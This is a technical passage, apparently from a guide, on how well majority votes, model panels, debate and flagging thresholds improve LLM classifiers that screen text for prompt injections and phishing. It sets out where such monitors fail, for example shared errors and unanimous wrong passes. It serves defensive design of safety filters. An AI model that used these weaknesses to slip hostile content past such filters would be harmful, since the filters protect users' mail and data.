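Two calls can't give tighter bounds, because each bound is the exact result for some possible set of texts. The variable classifier would reach 91.2% if it were always right on three quarters of the texts and right 60% of the time on the rest. It would reach 95.2% if it were always wrong on 3.6% of the texts and right 93.3% of the time on the rest. Both sets of texts give the same counts of 840, 120 and 40.

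A gain is certain when the lower bound exceeds μ, which simplifies to 2(μ − ν) > 1 − μ. The left side is the share of texts with exactly one correct verdict, and the right side is the share with none plus half the share with exactly one. So for a classifier whose single calls are right more than half the time, three votes are sure to beat one if texts with exactly one correct verdict are more than twice as common as texts with none. The variable classifier meets this condition, with 120 texts that have exactly one correct verdict and 40 that have none, but the steady one doesn't, with 40 and 80. The steady classifier might still gain up to 1.9 points from voting.

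The bottom row of the table shows that the result for three votes can't be extrapolated to larger numbers. Three votes are certain to improve the variable classifier's accuracy, but very many votes could reduce it to 84.2%, well below its accuracy with a single vote. That would happen if about 16% of the texts had a probability of being classified correctly just under one half. An operator who plans to use five or seven votes should therefore compute the bounds for that number. The bounds have no simple formula, but Liu gives a numerical procedure that needs only μ and ν.

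Test sets are samples, so the counts are uncertain. In the variable classifier's table, the number of texts with one correct verdict is 40 more than twice the number with none, and the standard error of that difference is about 17. The difference is 2.4 standard errors above zero, which is reasonable evidence of a gain. With 250 texts in the same proportions, the difference would be 10 with a standard error of about 8, and an operator could not be confident of a gain. Liu accounts for this uncertainty by finding the range of μ and ν compatible with the data and reporting the worst bound within it.

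The operator can use unlabelled texts to judge whether the full test is worth running. When two calls give different verdicts on the same text, exactly one is right, so the operator can count disagreements without labels. A majority of three votes changes accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate. If two calls disagree on 1% of live mail, the change is at most half a percentage point in either direction. For any number of votes, the change is at most the full disagreement rate. This follows from a bound for unlimited votes in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026).

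### Testing harmful and harmless texts separately

Accuracy over a mixed test set can hide changes in the false-alarm rate. Suppose the variable classifier's 1,000 texts were all harmful, and on another 1,000 harmless texts, both verdicts were correct for 975, one for 10 and neither for 15. Across all 2,000 texts, 130 have exactly one correct verdict and 55 have none, so the test predicts a gain in accuracy.

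Only the harmless texts fail the test, because 10 is less than twice 15. Their false-alarm rate is 2% with one call and between 1.5% and 2.25% with a majority of three. In the earlier stream of 100,000 texts with 1% harmful, the detection rate would certainly rise, but the number of false alarms could grow from 1,980 to about 2,230. Precision could change from 31% to between 29% and 39%.

The harmless set usually has to be larger. When only 2% of verdicts are wrong, 1,000 texts yield a few dozen informative cases, and the bounds based on them are loose.

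The method also requires the two calls to be independent for a given text. A cache that returns a stored answer breaks this condition. Liu tested the problem on 128 school mathematics questions by storing each answer and returning it three times. The first two calls then always agreed, so the estimated bounds allowed no change, but the accuracy with more calls differed from the prediction by up to 0.78 points. An operator should turn off response caching before running the test.

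### Gains in practice

Liu tried the method on two yes-or-no tasks. In QQP, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. Three open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters judged 8,192 examples per task, five times each, at three temperatures. Some of the results:

| Model and task | Temperature | One call correct | Error correlation | Gain from five votes (points) |
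|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, QQP | 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| | 1 | 62.2% | 0.43 | +1.92 |
| | 2 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +2.57 |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI | 0.2 | 83.0% | 0.87 | +0.08 |
| | 1 | 81.5% | 0.64 | +1.21 |
| | 2 | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, QNLI | 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| | 1 | 84.1% | 0.91 | +0.17 |
| | 2 | 83.9% | 0.87 | +0.14 |

Voting improved accuracy most where the calls varied most, but more variation did not always lead to higher final accuracy. On QQP, Llama was right about 65% of the time with one call at a temperature of 0.2. With five votes, it was right only about 64% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 63% at 2. Raising the temperature made each call less accurate, and voting did not make up for the loss. Operators should therefore compare the final accuracy of each setup rather than the gain from voting.

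The test can rule voting out, as it did for Qwen at 0.2. The model's two calls disagreed on only 51 of the 8,192 examples, while both were wrong on 1,272. After allowing for sampling error, Liu concludes that neither three nor five votes could add as much as half a point.

The method also guaranteed a gain in two further setups, which were chosen in advance and tested on fresh examples. In the first, Llama judged longer QQP pairs at a temperature of 2. Of 6,144 pairs, 2,310 had exactly one correct verdict from two calls, more than twice the 966 that had none. In the second, Phi-4-mini judged QNLI examples at the same temperature, with the wording of the question changed at random on each call. Here 1,770 examples had exactly one correct verdict and 709 had none. After allowing for sampling error, the method guaranteed gains of at least 0.70 points in the first setup and 0.72 in the second.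 A third call on 1,024 of the examples in each setup then produced gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points, well above those minimums.

Neither result strongly supports voting. Phi-4-mini was right on 81.2% of examples with three votes over random wordings, but a single call with one plain wording was right on 84.3% of the same examples. Much of the error that voting removed came from the random wordings themselves.

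The evidence closest to safety work comes from *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It tested 20 models, most released in 2024, on multiple-choice questions about law and personal safety, drawn mainly from mainland Chinese and Hong Kong sources. A majority vote raised the average accuracy of 18 of the models. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 2.4, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers hardly varied, barely changed. Vicuna-13B, which was right only 30% of the time, lost 0.6 points.

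Those results may overstate how much voting helps with a flag-or-pass decision. Vicuna-7B gained the most, although a single answer was right only about 45% of the time. With several options, wrong votes can split between them, so the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes. With two labels, all the wrong votes go to the same label, so if the model usually passes a harmful text, the majority vote will usually pass it too.

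Fortuna and Bertalanič directly measured the correlation between errors in repeated samples from the same model. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics, knowledge and science questions, at a temperature of 0.4 and with up to 30 calls per question. The correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78, almost the same as in the steady classifier's table above. Going from two votes to 30 raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the question set.

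Eleven of the models gave their answer before any explanation. The other two reasoned first, and their correlation was lower (0.66 on average, against 0.81). With thirty votes, one of these two gained 7.2 points and the other 2.8, while the models that answered first changed by between −1.0 and +1.0. This supports the expectation that voting helps most with classifiers that reason before their verdict, and it fits the gains that Haldar and Hockenmaier found with three votes.

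Recent commercial models can give the same wrong answer every time they are asked. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the same request twelve times for each of 30 statements. Its label for each statement never changed, and five of the 30 labels were wrong. Voting over the twelve answers could not have changed any label, including the five wrong ones.

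Zhang and colleagues tested four systems on 93 further contracts. They gave each system four versions of the request, three times each, which produced twelve answers per contract. When all twelve agreed, the answer was correct 92% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 80% of the time for Jev, a system built to choose among fixed options, whose answers were the most consistent. A unanimous "pass" on a suspicious e-mail is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and so is the stable verdict Yagubyan obtained from 11 trials.

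On this evidence, one call remains the default for a classifier that writes its label first, unless the two-call test indicates a worthwhile gain from more. For a classifier that reasons first, three votes are worth testing. Using five needs a separate justification, because even under ideal conditions, going from three votes to five helps much less than going from one to three.

### Stopping early

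An operator who wants a majority of three verdicts can usually stop after two calls. If the first two verdicts agree, the third can't change the result, so the operator needs a third call only when they disagree. If each call is independently right 90% of the time, the first two disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the average is 2.18 calls per text.

The average number of calls per text is two plus the rate at which the first two calls disagree, which gives 2.12 for the variable classifier and 2.04 for the steady one. In the stream of 100,000 texts, with independent errors, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the total falls from 300,000 calls to about 204,000. The program can send the first two calls together, but a text that needs a third takes longer because it has to wait for a second round.

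With five votes, the classifier can likewise stop as soon as three agree. It can also stop when one label leads by a set number of votes, with no fixed total. This is the simplest form of the sequential tests that the statistician Abraham Wald developed. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) traces the stopping rules that researchers now apply to language models back to these tests. The table compares the rules above on the two classifiers from the start of this section, both of which catch 90% of harmful texts with one call.

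| Rule | Average calls, equally hard texts | Detection rate, equally hard texts | Detection rate, two groups of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Majority of three, stop when two agree | 2.18 | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| Stop when one label leads by two | 2.44 | 98.8% | 90.1% |
| Majority of five, stop when three agree | 3.32 | 99.1% | 90.1% |

When all texts are equally hard, the lead-by-two rule is nearly as accurate as five votes and uses about a quarter fewer calls, because it makes extra calls only when the verdicts conflict. On a text where the model is evenly split, the rule needs four calls on average and occasionally many more, so a live filter would need to cap the number of calls. When there are two groups of texts, none of the rules helps much, because stopping early saves calls but doesn't correct errors that the model repeats.

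Other rules estimate how likely the current leader is to win in the long run. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes one from 2023, called Adaptive-Consistency, which starts by treating every long-run vote share as equally likely. After v₁ votes for the leading label and v₂ for the other, the leader's long-run share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and sampling stops once the probability that this share exceeds one half is high enough. After k unanimous votes, that probability is 1 − 0.5^(k + 1), or 87.5% after two votes and 96.9% after four. A 95% threshold therefore requires at least four calls, or at least seven if one vote dissents.

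The starting assumption poorly fits a filter whose verdicts are nearly always unanimous, so the rule requires more model calls than necessary. An operator could replace the assumption with the spread of vote shares measured on labelled texts.

Such a rule can also stop too soon on a borderline text, because it checks after every vote and each check is another chance to stop on votes that agree by luck. If a model is evenly split on a text, its first four votes agree one time in eight, and the rule would then report 97% confidence in a majority that doesn't exist. *CITE* (2026) presents a method that keeps the risk of wrongly naming a most common answer below a chosen level, however often the operator checks and whenever sampling stops. The method takes more calls. With two labels and a 5% limit, even a unanimous run must reach six votes, since five agree by chance 6.25% of the time on an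 evenly split text. The method suits an audit of disputed decisions better than a filter that has to deliver mail quickly.

Published savings from early stopping look large partly because they are measured against many calls, whereas a filter that plans on three calls can save at most one. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence in each answer as well as the vote count. On five sets of reasoning problems, it cut the average from 16.0 calls to 6.7 while staying within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy.

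Using a single call without voting saves more than voting with fewer calls. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), which studies small models, notes that cutting five calls to two reduces the cost by a factor of 2.5 at most, and argues for deciding whether to vote on each prompt. If the classifier writes its label first, the operator can call again only when the label's probability is close to one half. If it reasons first, a second call is the cheapest way to tell whether a text is borderline.

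## Voting across different models and prompts

Repeating a call can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, so an operator may prefer to collect votes from several models. If one model never recognises an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet cell, a model with different training may catch it. But different models also make many of the same mistakes. In several tests a panel of models barely beat its best member, and in some it did worse.

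### How shared errors limit a panel

Suppose that n models vote on a set of harmful texts, that each has the detection rate D, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. This r is the error correlation from the discussion of repeated calls, where its symbol was ρ. Counting a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, the share of flags among the n votes has the variance

D(1 − D) · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

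Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, use this formula to explain why panels of similar judges gain little. With m independent votes, the variance would be D(1 − D)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.37, three models are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, five to 2.0 and fifteen to 2.4. Adding more models cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.7. The operator should measure r separately on harmful and harmless texts, since two models may miss the same attacks but raise different false alarms.

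The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't give the error rate. For that, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a model in which each member compares a hidden score with a cut-off. The score has a part W that all members share and a part ε of the member's own:

score = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · ε.

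Both parts follow a standard normal distribution. W changes from text to text and stands for whatever makes a text hard for everyone. A member errs when its score exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), where p is its chance of a correct verdict and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a very large panel the individual parts cancel out, so the majority errs whenever √ρ · W alone exceeds the cut-off. The error rate therefore never falls below

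Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84, and dividing by √0.6 gives 1.09. About 14% of a normal distribution lies above 1.09, so an unlimited majority still errs on 14% of texts. Most of the possible improvement comes from the first few members:

| Members, each right on 80% of texts | Error rate, independent errors | Error rate, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.0% |
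| 5 | 5.8% | 16.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13.9% |

It is easy to confuse ρ, the correlation between the hidden scores, with r, the smaller correlation between the verdicts. In this example, ρ = 0.6 corresponds to r = 0.37. An operator who used 0.37 in place of ρ in the formula for the floor would expect an error rate of 8% instead of 14%. The conversion also depends on how often the members err. If they err on 2% of texts, ρ = 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.22.

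In the invented stream of 100,000 texts, one model misses 100 attacks and raises 1,980 false alarms. If the errors of three such models have a correlation of ρ = 0.6 on both attacks and harmless texts, their majority vote misses about 73 attacks and raises about 990 false alarms. Precision rises from 31% to 48%, which is a useful gain but far below the 89% they would reach if their errors were independent.

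### How strongly models' errors correlate

Li and Hai's study, from July 2026, measured these correlations by asking 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known labels. Twenty were open models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, and eight were larger models reached through online services, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The items came from four tasks:

- 400 claims to check against a piece of evidence
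- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half with a planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 of them with a planted bug
- 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions

None of this material was hostile. Every model answered with a single word, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, which produced 174,384 votes.

Repeated samples from one model had a median ρ of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. For open models from different families, the mean was 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that deserved rejection. Votes from different models are therefore more independent than repeated votes from one model, but the models still share much of their error. The correlations varied widely between pairs, and the middle 90% ranged from about 0.24 to 0.85. If each model is right 80% of the time, those two correlations give error floors of about 4% and 18%,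 respectively.

Models from different companies may still make similar errors. On items that deserved rejection, pairs from the same family had a lower average correlation (0.48) than pairs from different families (0.60). The groups differed in size and ability, and once Li and Hai allowed for ability and task, they could not distinguish the two groups' correlations.

Reasoning before the verdict may help. When eleven of the open models reasoned first, the correlation on items that deserved rejection fell by 0.13 to 0.36 in all four tasks, although the fall in mathematics could be due to chance. For the eight larger models, the correlation did not clearly change in the two tasks with enough data. Reasoning also made repeated samples from the same model less alike. In a test of five models on the claims, the average ρ for repeated samples fell from 1.00 to 0.80, which fits the earlier evidence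 that repeated votes help most when a model reasons first.

Li and Hai then tested whether an operator could use such measurements. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on the odd-numbered items, chose a voting threshold for each panel of three to nine votes, and measured the result on the even-numbered items. Their loss adds the share of good items rejected to a weight times the share of bad items approved, with weights from 0.25 to 4. Multiplied by 100, the average losses were:

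| Rule | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Threshold chosen by cost, treating errors as independent | 52.50 |
| Threshold chosen by cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Choosing the threshold by cost produced 82% of the improvement. Modelling the correlations produced the other 18%, or 1.73 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), so this gain is probably real but small. Modelling the correlations helped more with forecasting a panel's performance, reducing the typical error in predicted loss from 0.19 to 0.09. Choosing the threshold cut the loss by about 20% in panels that mixed different models but by only 2% in panels that repeated one model.

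Larger panels helped less than their size would suggest. Increasing the panel from three random members to 25 lowered the loss from 0.245 to 0.194 on the claims and from 0.527 to 0.458 on the programs. On mathematics, where many of the small models were close to guessing, the loss rose from 0.895 to 0.921.

Unanimity can also mislead when panel members' errors correlate more on bad items than on good ones. In one of Li and Hai's calculated examples, nine approvals from a nine-member panel were weaker evidence of quality than eight, because members who share an error typically all agree. A unanimous "pass" from a panel therefore warrants the same caution as one from repeated calls.

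The figure of 0.6 may not apply to good filters, because the estimation method can't handle a model that approves or rejects more than 95% of one kind of item. A filter with a 2% false-alarm rate passes 98% of harmless texts, so the method can't cover it. The correlation between the false alarms of good filters therefore remains largely unmeasured.

### Equal votes from unequal models

When panel members are about equally accurate, shared errors are the main limit on an equally weighted vote. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on whether answers to mathematics, science and general questions matched a reference answer. They formed all ten possible three-member panels from the five best models. The panels were right on 88.82% to 89.61% of 64,824 judgments, while the best single model, Phi-4, was right on 89.55%. The best panel's lead of 0.06 percentage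 points is half the standard error of about 0.12, and choosing the best of ten panels inflates that lead. Phi-4 alone is the better choice because it needs a third as many calls.

A larger gap appeared when the members differed widely in ability. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 90.5%. The researchers attribute the gap to correlated errors, with good reason, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But the panel also included models that were right on only 58% of the questions. The average member scored about 75%, so voting was still much better than picking a model at random.

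Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This figure is weak evidence of what a flag-or-pass panel could achieve. If one program flagged everything and another passed everything, one of them would always be right, but a vote between them would be useless.

Unequal ability can sink a vote even when errors are fully independent. If three models are right on 95%, 70% and 70% of texts, their majority is right on

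0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.49 = 88.9%,

where 0.91 is the chance that at least one weaker model is right and 0.49 the chance that both are. This is six points worse than the strong model alone. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 80%, the majority reaches 92.8% and does beat its best member. A disappointing vote therefore doesn't prove that errors correlate, although Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, drew that conclusion when a vote of older models on the tone of financial news gained little.

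An early test on hostile content followed the same pattern. In *To Ensemble or Not*, Trad and Chehab (2024) asked five models to sort 1,000 web addresses, half of them phishing. GPT-4, the strongest model, classified up to 94.6% correctly, and Llama 2, the weakest, at most 83.0%. The five-model vote never beat GPT-4. A vote of the other three models, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and PaLM 2, beat each of them individually. However, Trad and Chehab selected those three after seeing results on the same addresses, and the comparison left out GPT-4, which an operator would otherwise have used.

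### Weighted votes

One possible remedy is to give better models more weight. If the models' errors are independent, the weights can be calculated from each model's detection rate D and false-alarm rate F. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is harmful by D/F, and a pass multiplies them by (1 − D)/(1 − F). A model's flags and passes can therefore deserve quite different weights.

Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, provide the closest test for a filter. Working at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, they collected 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots, including instructions that look like attacks, and generated 159 attacks with an automated tool. Five models judged each prompt at temperature 0 after filling in a structured analysis. Their precision and detection rates imply the following counts and,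 if only 1% of prompts were attacks, the precision in the last column:

| Model | Attacks flagged (of 159) | False alarms (of 770) | Precision at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 125 | 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 132 | 15 | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142 | 28 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 138 | 30 | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 146 | 37 | 16% |

A flag from GPT-5.1 multiplies the odds of an attack by about 200, though this estimate rests on only three false alarms. A flag from Gemini 3 Flash multiplies them by about 19. A pass from GPT-5.1 multiplies the odds by 0.21 and a pass from Gemini by 0.09, so Gemini's pass is stronger evidence that there is no attack. A vote that weights the models equally ignores these differences, but multiplying the factors together counts the same evidence twice when two models share their errors.

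Le and colleagues searched for weights directly. Each model produced a score from 0 to 1, based on its verdict and stated confidence, and the system compared a weighted average of the scores with a cut-off. They chose weights and cut-off on four fifths of the prompts, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test. The table gives F1 scores:

| Panel size | Best panel | F1 | Panels that beat every smaller panel they contain |
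|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | The same two and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | The same three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

The best pair made roughly six fewer errors than one model across 929 prompts, and the researchers picked the winning panels from 25 candidates. The two best partners came from the same company, which again suggests that a model's maker is a poor guide to choosing partners. Adding a member often lowered the score, even though a search for weights should be able to reduce a useless member's influence. The search probably overfitted the training prompts, since each training portion contained only about 127 attacks.

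The F1 score is also the wrong target for a filter that sees few attacks. The five models' F1 scores ranged only from 0.84 to 0.87 at a common cut-off, but their precision at 1% attacks differed by a factor of four. Weights chosen on data where 17% of prompts are attacks could raise detection but cause far too many false alarms on live traffic. Before tuning weights, an operator should reweight the test results to the expected prevalence of attacks.

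A panel also has to wait for its slowest model. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 5.9 seconds in these tests, compared with 1.5 seconds for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which Singapore's service uses on its own. Le and colleagues recommend the pair of GPT models for labelling data offline.

Another way of weighting is to accept the answer of the most confident model. *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025) describes this for three small models trained to recognise phishing mail. A model's confidence is the geometric mean of its answer's token probabilities, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The method depends on these scores being comparable across models. If one model scores 0.99 whether it is right or wrong, the method will accept its answer over the others' on most texts.

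### Debate

In a debate, models read one another's arguments before the final verdict. A model that noticed something can then persuade the rest, but the models' errors also become less independent. Laddha and colleagues had three participants give separate verdicts, then criticise and revise them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Every debate did worse than its strongest member alone. Debates between copies of one model lost at least 0.7 points, and the best debate between different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives the participants little to discuss, so a model that was right can switch to another's confident wrong answer.

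Wu and Maslowski tried a courtroom-style method on prompt injections. They called the same model once to argue that the text is an attack, once to argue that it is harmless, and once to act as judge. The table compares this method with their single direct call on the same contest e-mails and harmless prompts as before.

| Model | Detection, direct | Detection, court | False alarms, direct | False alarms, court |
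|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

An argument for the defence made Gemma and Llama flag content less often. Llama's false alarms fell by less than half while its detection rate fell by three quarters, so a larger share of its flags were false alarms. Phi-4-mini improved on the first collection of attacks, but on a second its detection rate dropped from 48% to 32%. Raising the cut-off on a single call's score might also reduce false alarms, with one call instead of three, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. On the evidence so far, separate votes are a better use of three calls than a debate.

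### Different prompts for the same model

An operator with access to only one model can vary the prompt instead. Trad and Chehab ran each of their five models on the same task with zero, one and two examples, then took the majority of the three answers. For four models, the vote matched or beat the best single prompt. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the vote did slightly worse, because the one-example prompt was right on 87.9% of addresses and the other two on about 85.5%, so the two weaker prompts could outvote the better one. These small gains resemble Yi Liu's result with random wordings, where voting removed errors that the wordings had introduced.

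Changing the role a prompt assigns seems to have little effect on a strong judge's accuracy. Laddha and colleagues tested six roles, including strict, lenient and concerned with safety. With short answers, Qwen3-14B's accuracy stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% across all six. The errors could still fall on different items under different roles, so this doesn't rule out a gain from voting, but it gives no sign of one. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it was told to be lenient, so a prompt like that adds variety mainly by adding mistakes.

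Using prompts with different questions is more promising than rewording the same question. In Liu's test of planted instructions, a classifier asked about unrequested actions caught most attacks in code but almost none that changed the form of the assistant's answer. A second prompt could cover unwanted changes of form. The operator should treat a flag from either prompt as enough, rather than require a majority, because only one prompt may catch a given attack. The false alarms of both prompts would then count, so each needs a low false-alarm rate.

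### Choosing members from measured errors

To choose a panel, the operator runs every candidate model or prompt on the same labelled texts and records which texts each one gets wrong. A panel of three that votes by majority gets a text wrong when at least two of its members do. The number of such texts is the number of errors shared by each pair, added up over the three pairs, minus twice the number shared by all three members.

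Suppose that, on 1,000 harmful texts, model A misses 100, B misses 110, and C and D miss 140 each. B looks like the natural partner for A, but the overlaps favour the weaker models:

| Panel | Errors shared by each pair | Errors shared by all three | Missed by the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A and B 80, A and C 40, B and C 45 | 30 | 105 |
| A, C, D | A and C 40, A and D 40, C and D 35 | 20 | 75 |

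The panel with B misses more attacks than A does alone, while the panel with D misses 25 fewer. The operator should count errors on harmless texts in the same way.

The gain also has to be large enough to trust. The A, C, D panel corrects 40 of A's misses and introduces 15 new ones, a difference of 25 with a standard error of about 7. That would be convincing if the panel had been chosen in advance, but the best of the 120 trios that ten candidates can form will look good partly by luck. The operator should therefore select the panel on one half of the labelled texts and measure it on the other, as Li and Hai did, against the best single model and against three votes from that model. If the panel doesn't do better on the second half, the operator should use the best single model.

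## How many votes should be needed to flag a text

The number of votes needed to flag a text should depend on how much harm each kind of error can do. A missed injection might make an assistant forward private mail to a stranger, while a false alarm might only delay a newsletter. Most systems ignore this difference and follow the majority, whether the votes come from one model or a panel. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without any change to the model. In Li and Hai's panels, this step produced most of the improvement over a simple majority.

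### From any vote to every vote

A k-of-n rule flags a text when at least k of its n votes are "flag". At k = 1 one vote is enough, and at k = n the votes must be unanimous. Some papers instead state the rule as the number of votes needed to accept an input. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries of one to six models that accept a database query only if every member approves it. This is equivalent to k = 1, because one vote against the query rejects it, so each added member is another chance of rejection.

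Suppose that five independent votes each have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The binomial formula for the jury theorem, summed from k instead of from the majority, gives both error rates of the whole vote:

| Flags needed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average calls on a harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.6% | 4.80 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.38% | 4.07 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.008% | 3.06 |
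| 4 | 91.9% | below 0.0001% | 2.04 |
| 5 | 59.0% | almost none | 1.02 |

Requiring two votes to flag a text, rather than one, removes 96% of the false alarms with almost no loss of detection. If a fifth vote is required, the classifier misses a third of the attacks, with almost no further reduction in false alarms.

The last column is for a program that makes one call at a time and stops once the result is decided. Clearing a text takes five pass verdicts if one flag is enough to flag it, but only one if all five calls must flag it. Most mail is harmless, so a low threshold also makes the filter more expensive to run.

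### Putting a price on each error

Let π be the prevalence, D and F the detection and false-alarm rates of the whole vote at a given threshold, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. The expected loss per text is

π(1 − D)M + (1 − π)F·A.

For the invented stream of 100,000 texts with 1% harmful, the five thresholds give the following losses, counted in false alarms:

| Flags needed | Missed attacks | False alarms | Loss if a miss costs 50 false alarms | Loss if a miss costs 10 |
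|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 9,512 | 9,512 | 9,512 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 380 | 403 | 385 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 436 | 93 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.1 | 4,073 | 815 |
| 5 | 410 | 0 | 20,476 | 4,095 |

Requiring two votes is best if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring three is best if it is 10 times as bad. The choice between them affects only the texts with exactly two votes. About 8.1 of these are harmful and 373 are harmless, so flagging them is worthwhile if a miss is more than 373/8.1, or about 46, times as bad as a false alarm. In general, the operator should flag texts with a given number of votes if the harmful share of them exceeds A/(A + M), where A is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. This threshold is 2% when M is 50 times A and 9% when it is 10 times A.

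The best threshold depends as much on how common harmful texts are as on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one text in ten is harmful, requiring two votes is better than requiring three if a miss is more than 4.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in a thousand is harmful, a miss must be more than 464 times as bad.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, cite estimates that 13% to 35% of text messages are spam, depending on the method and date of measurement. They argue that false alarms are the worse error for text messages, because a false alarm hides a message the recipient was waiting for, while a miss only lets an advertisement through. They recommend more protection against false alarms for bank messages and one-time passcodes than for marketing-heavy traffic. A mail filter could likewise use different thresholds for known correspondents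 and strangers.

Operators who can't quantify the harm of a missed attack can cap the false-alarm rate and use the lowest threshold that stays within the cap. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares checkers of mathematical solutions this way, with caps that let them reject at most 0%, 5% or 10% of correct solutions. At the 5% cap, a single judgment from the open model gpt-oss-120b caught 54.4% of wrong solutions in one of three collections and none in the other two, where it exceeded the cap and had to be replaced by accepting every solution. In the table of independent votes, a 1% cap gives a threshold of two votes.

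### Counting votes on labelled texts

The losses above are far too low for most real classifiers, because their errors repeat from one vote to the next. Collecting five votes on every labelled text and counting how many harmful and harmless texts received no flags, one flag, two flags and so on gives an estimate that doesn't assume the votes are independent.

This example uses an invented classifier whose single calls have the same 90% and 2% rates as before. The operator tests it on 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless texts, then multiplies the harmless counts by 9.9 to match the stream's mix of harmful and harmless texts.

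| Flags received | Harmful texts | Harmless texts in the test | Harmless texts in the stream | Share harmful in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 9,674 | 95,773 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 891 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 15 | 50 | 495 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 396 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 396 | 11.2% |
| 5 | 835 | 106 | 1,049 | 44.3% |

Adding up the rows gives the errors at each threshold. At a threshold of three, for example, the misses are the 90 harmful texts (55 + 20 + 15) with fewer than three flags.

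| Flags needed | Missed attacks | False alarms | Loss if a miss costs 50 | Loss if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 3,227 | 5,977 | 3,777 |
| 2 | 75 | 2,336 | 6,086 | 3,086 |
| 3 | 90 | 1,841 | 6,341 | 2,741 |
| 4 | 115 | 1,445 | 7,195 | 2,595 |
| 5 | 165 | 1,049 | 9,299 | 2,699 |

The best threshold is now one vote when a miss is given the higher of the two weights, and four when it is given the lower. With independent votes, a threshold of three was best if a miss was as bad as about 0.1 to 46 false alarms, so most operators could have used a majority vote by default. With these counts, three is best only if a miss is as bad as 16 to 33 false alarms.

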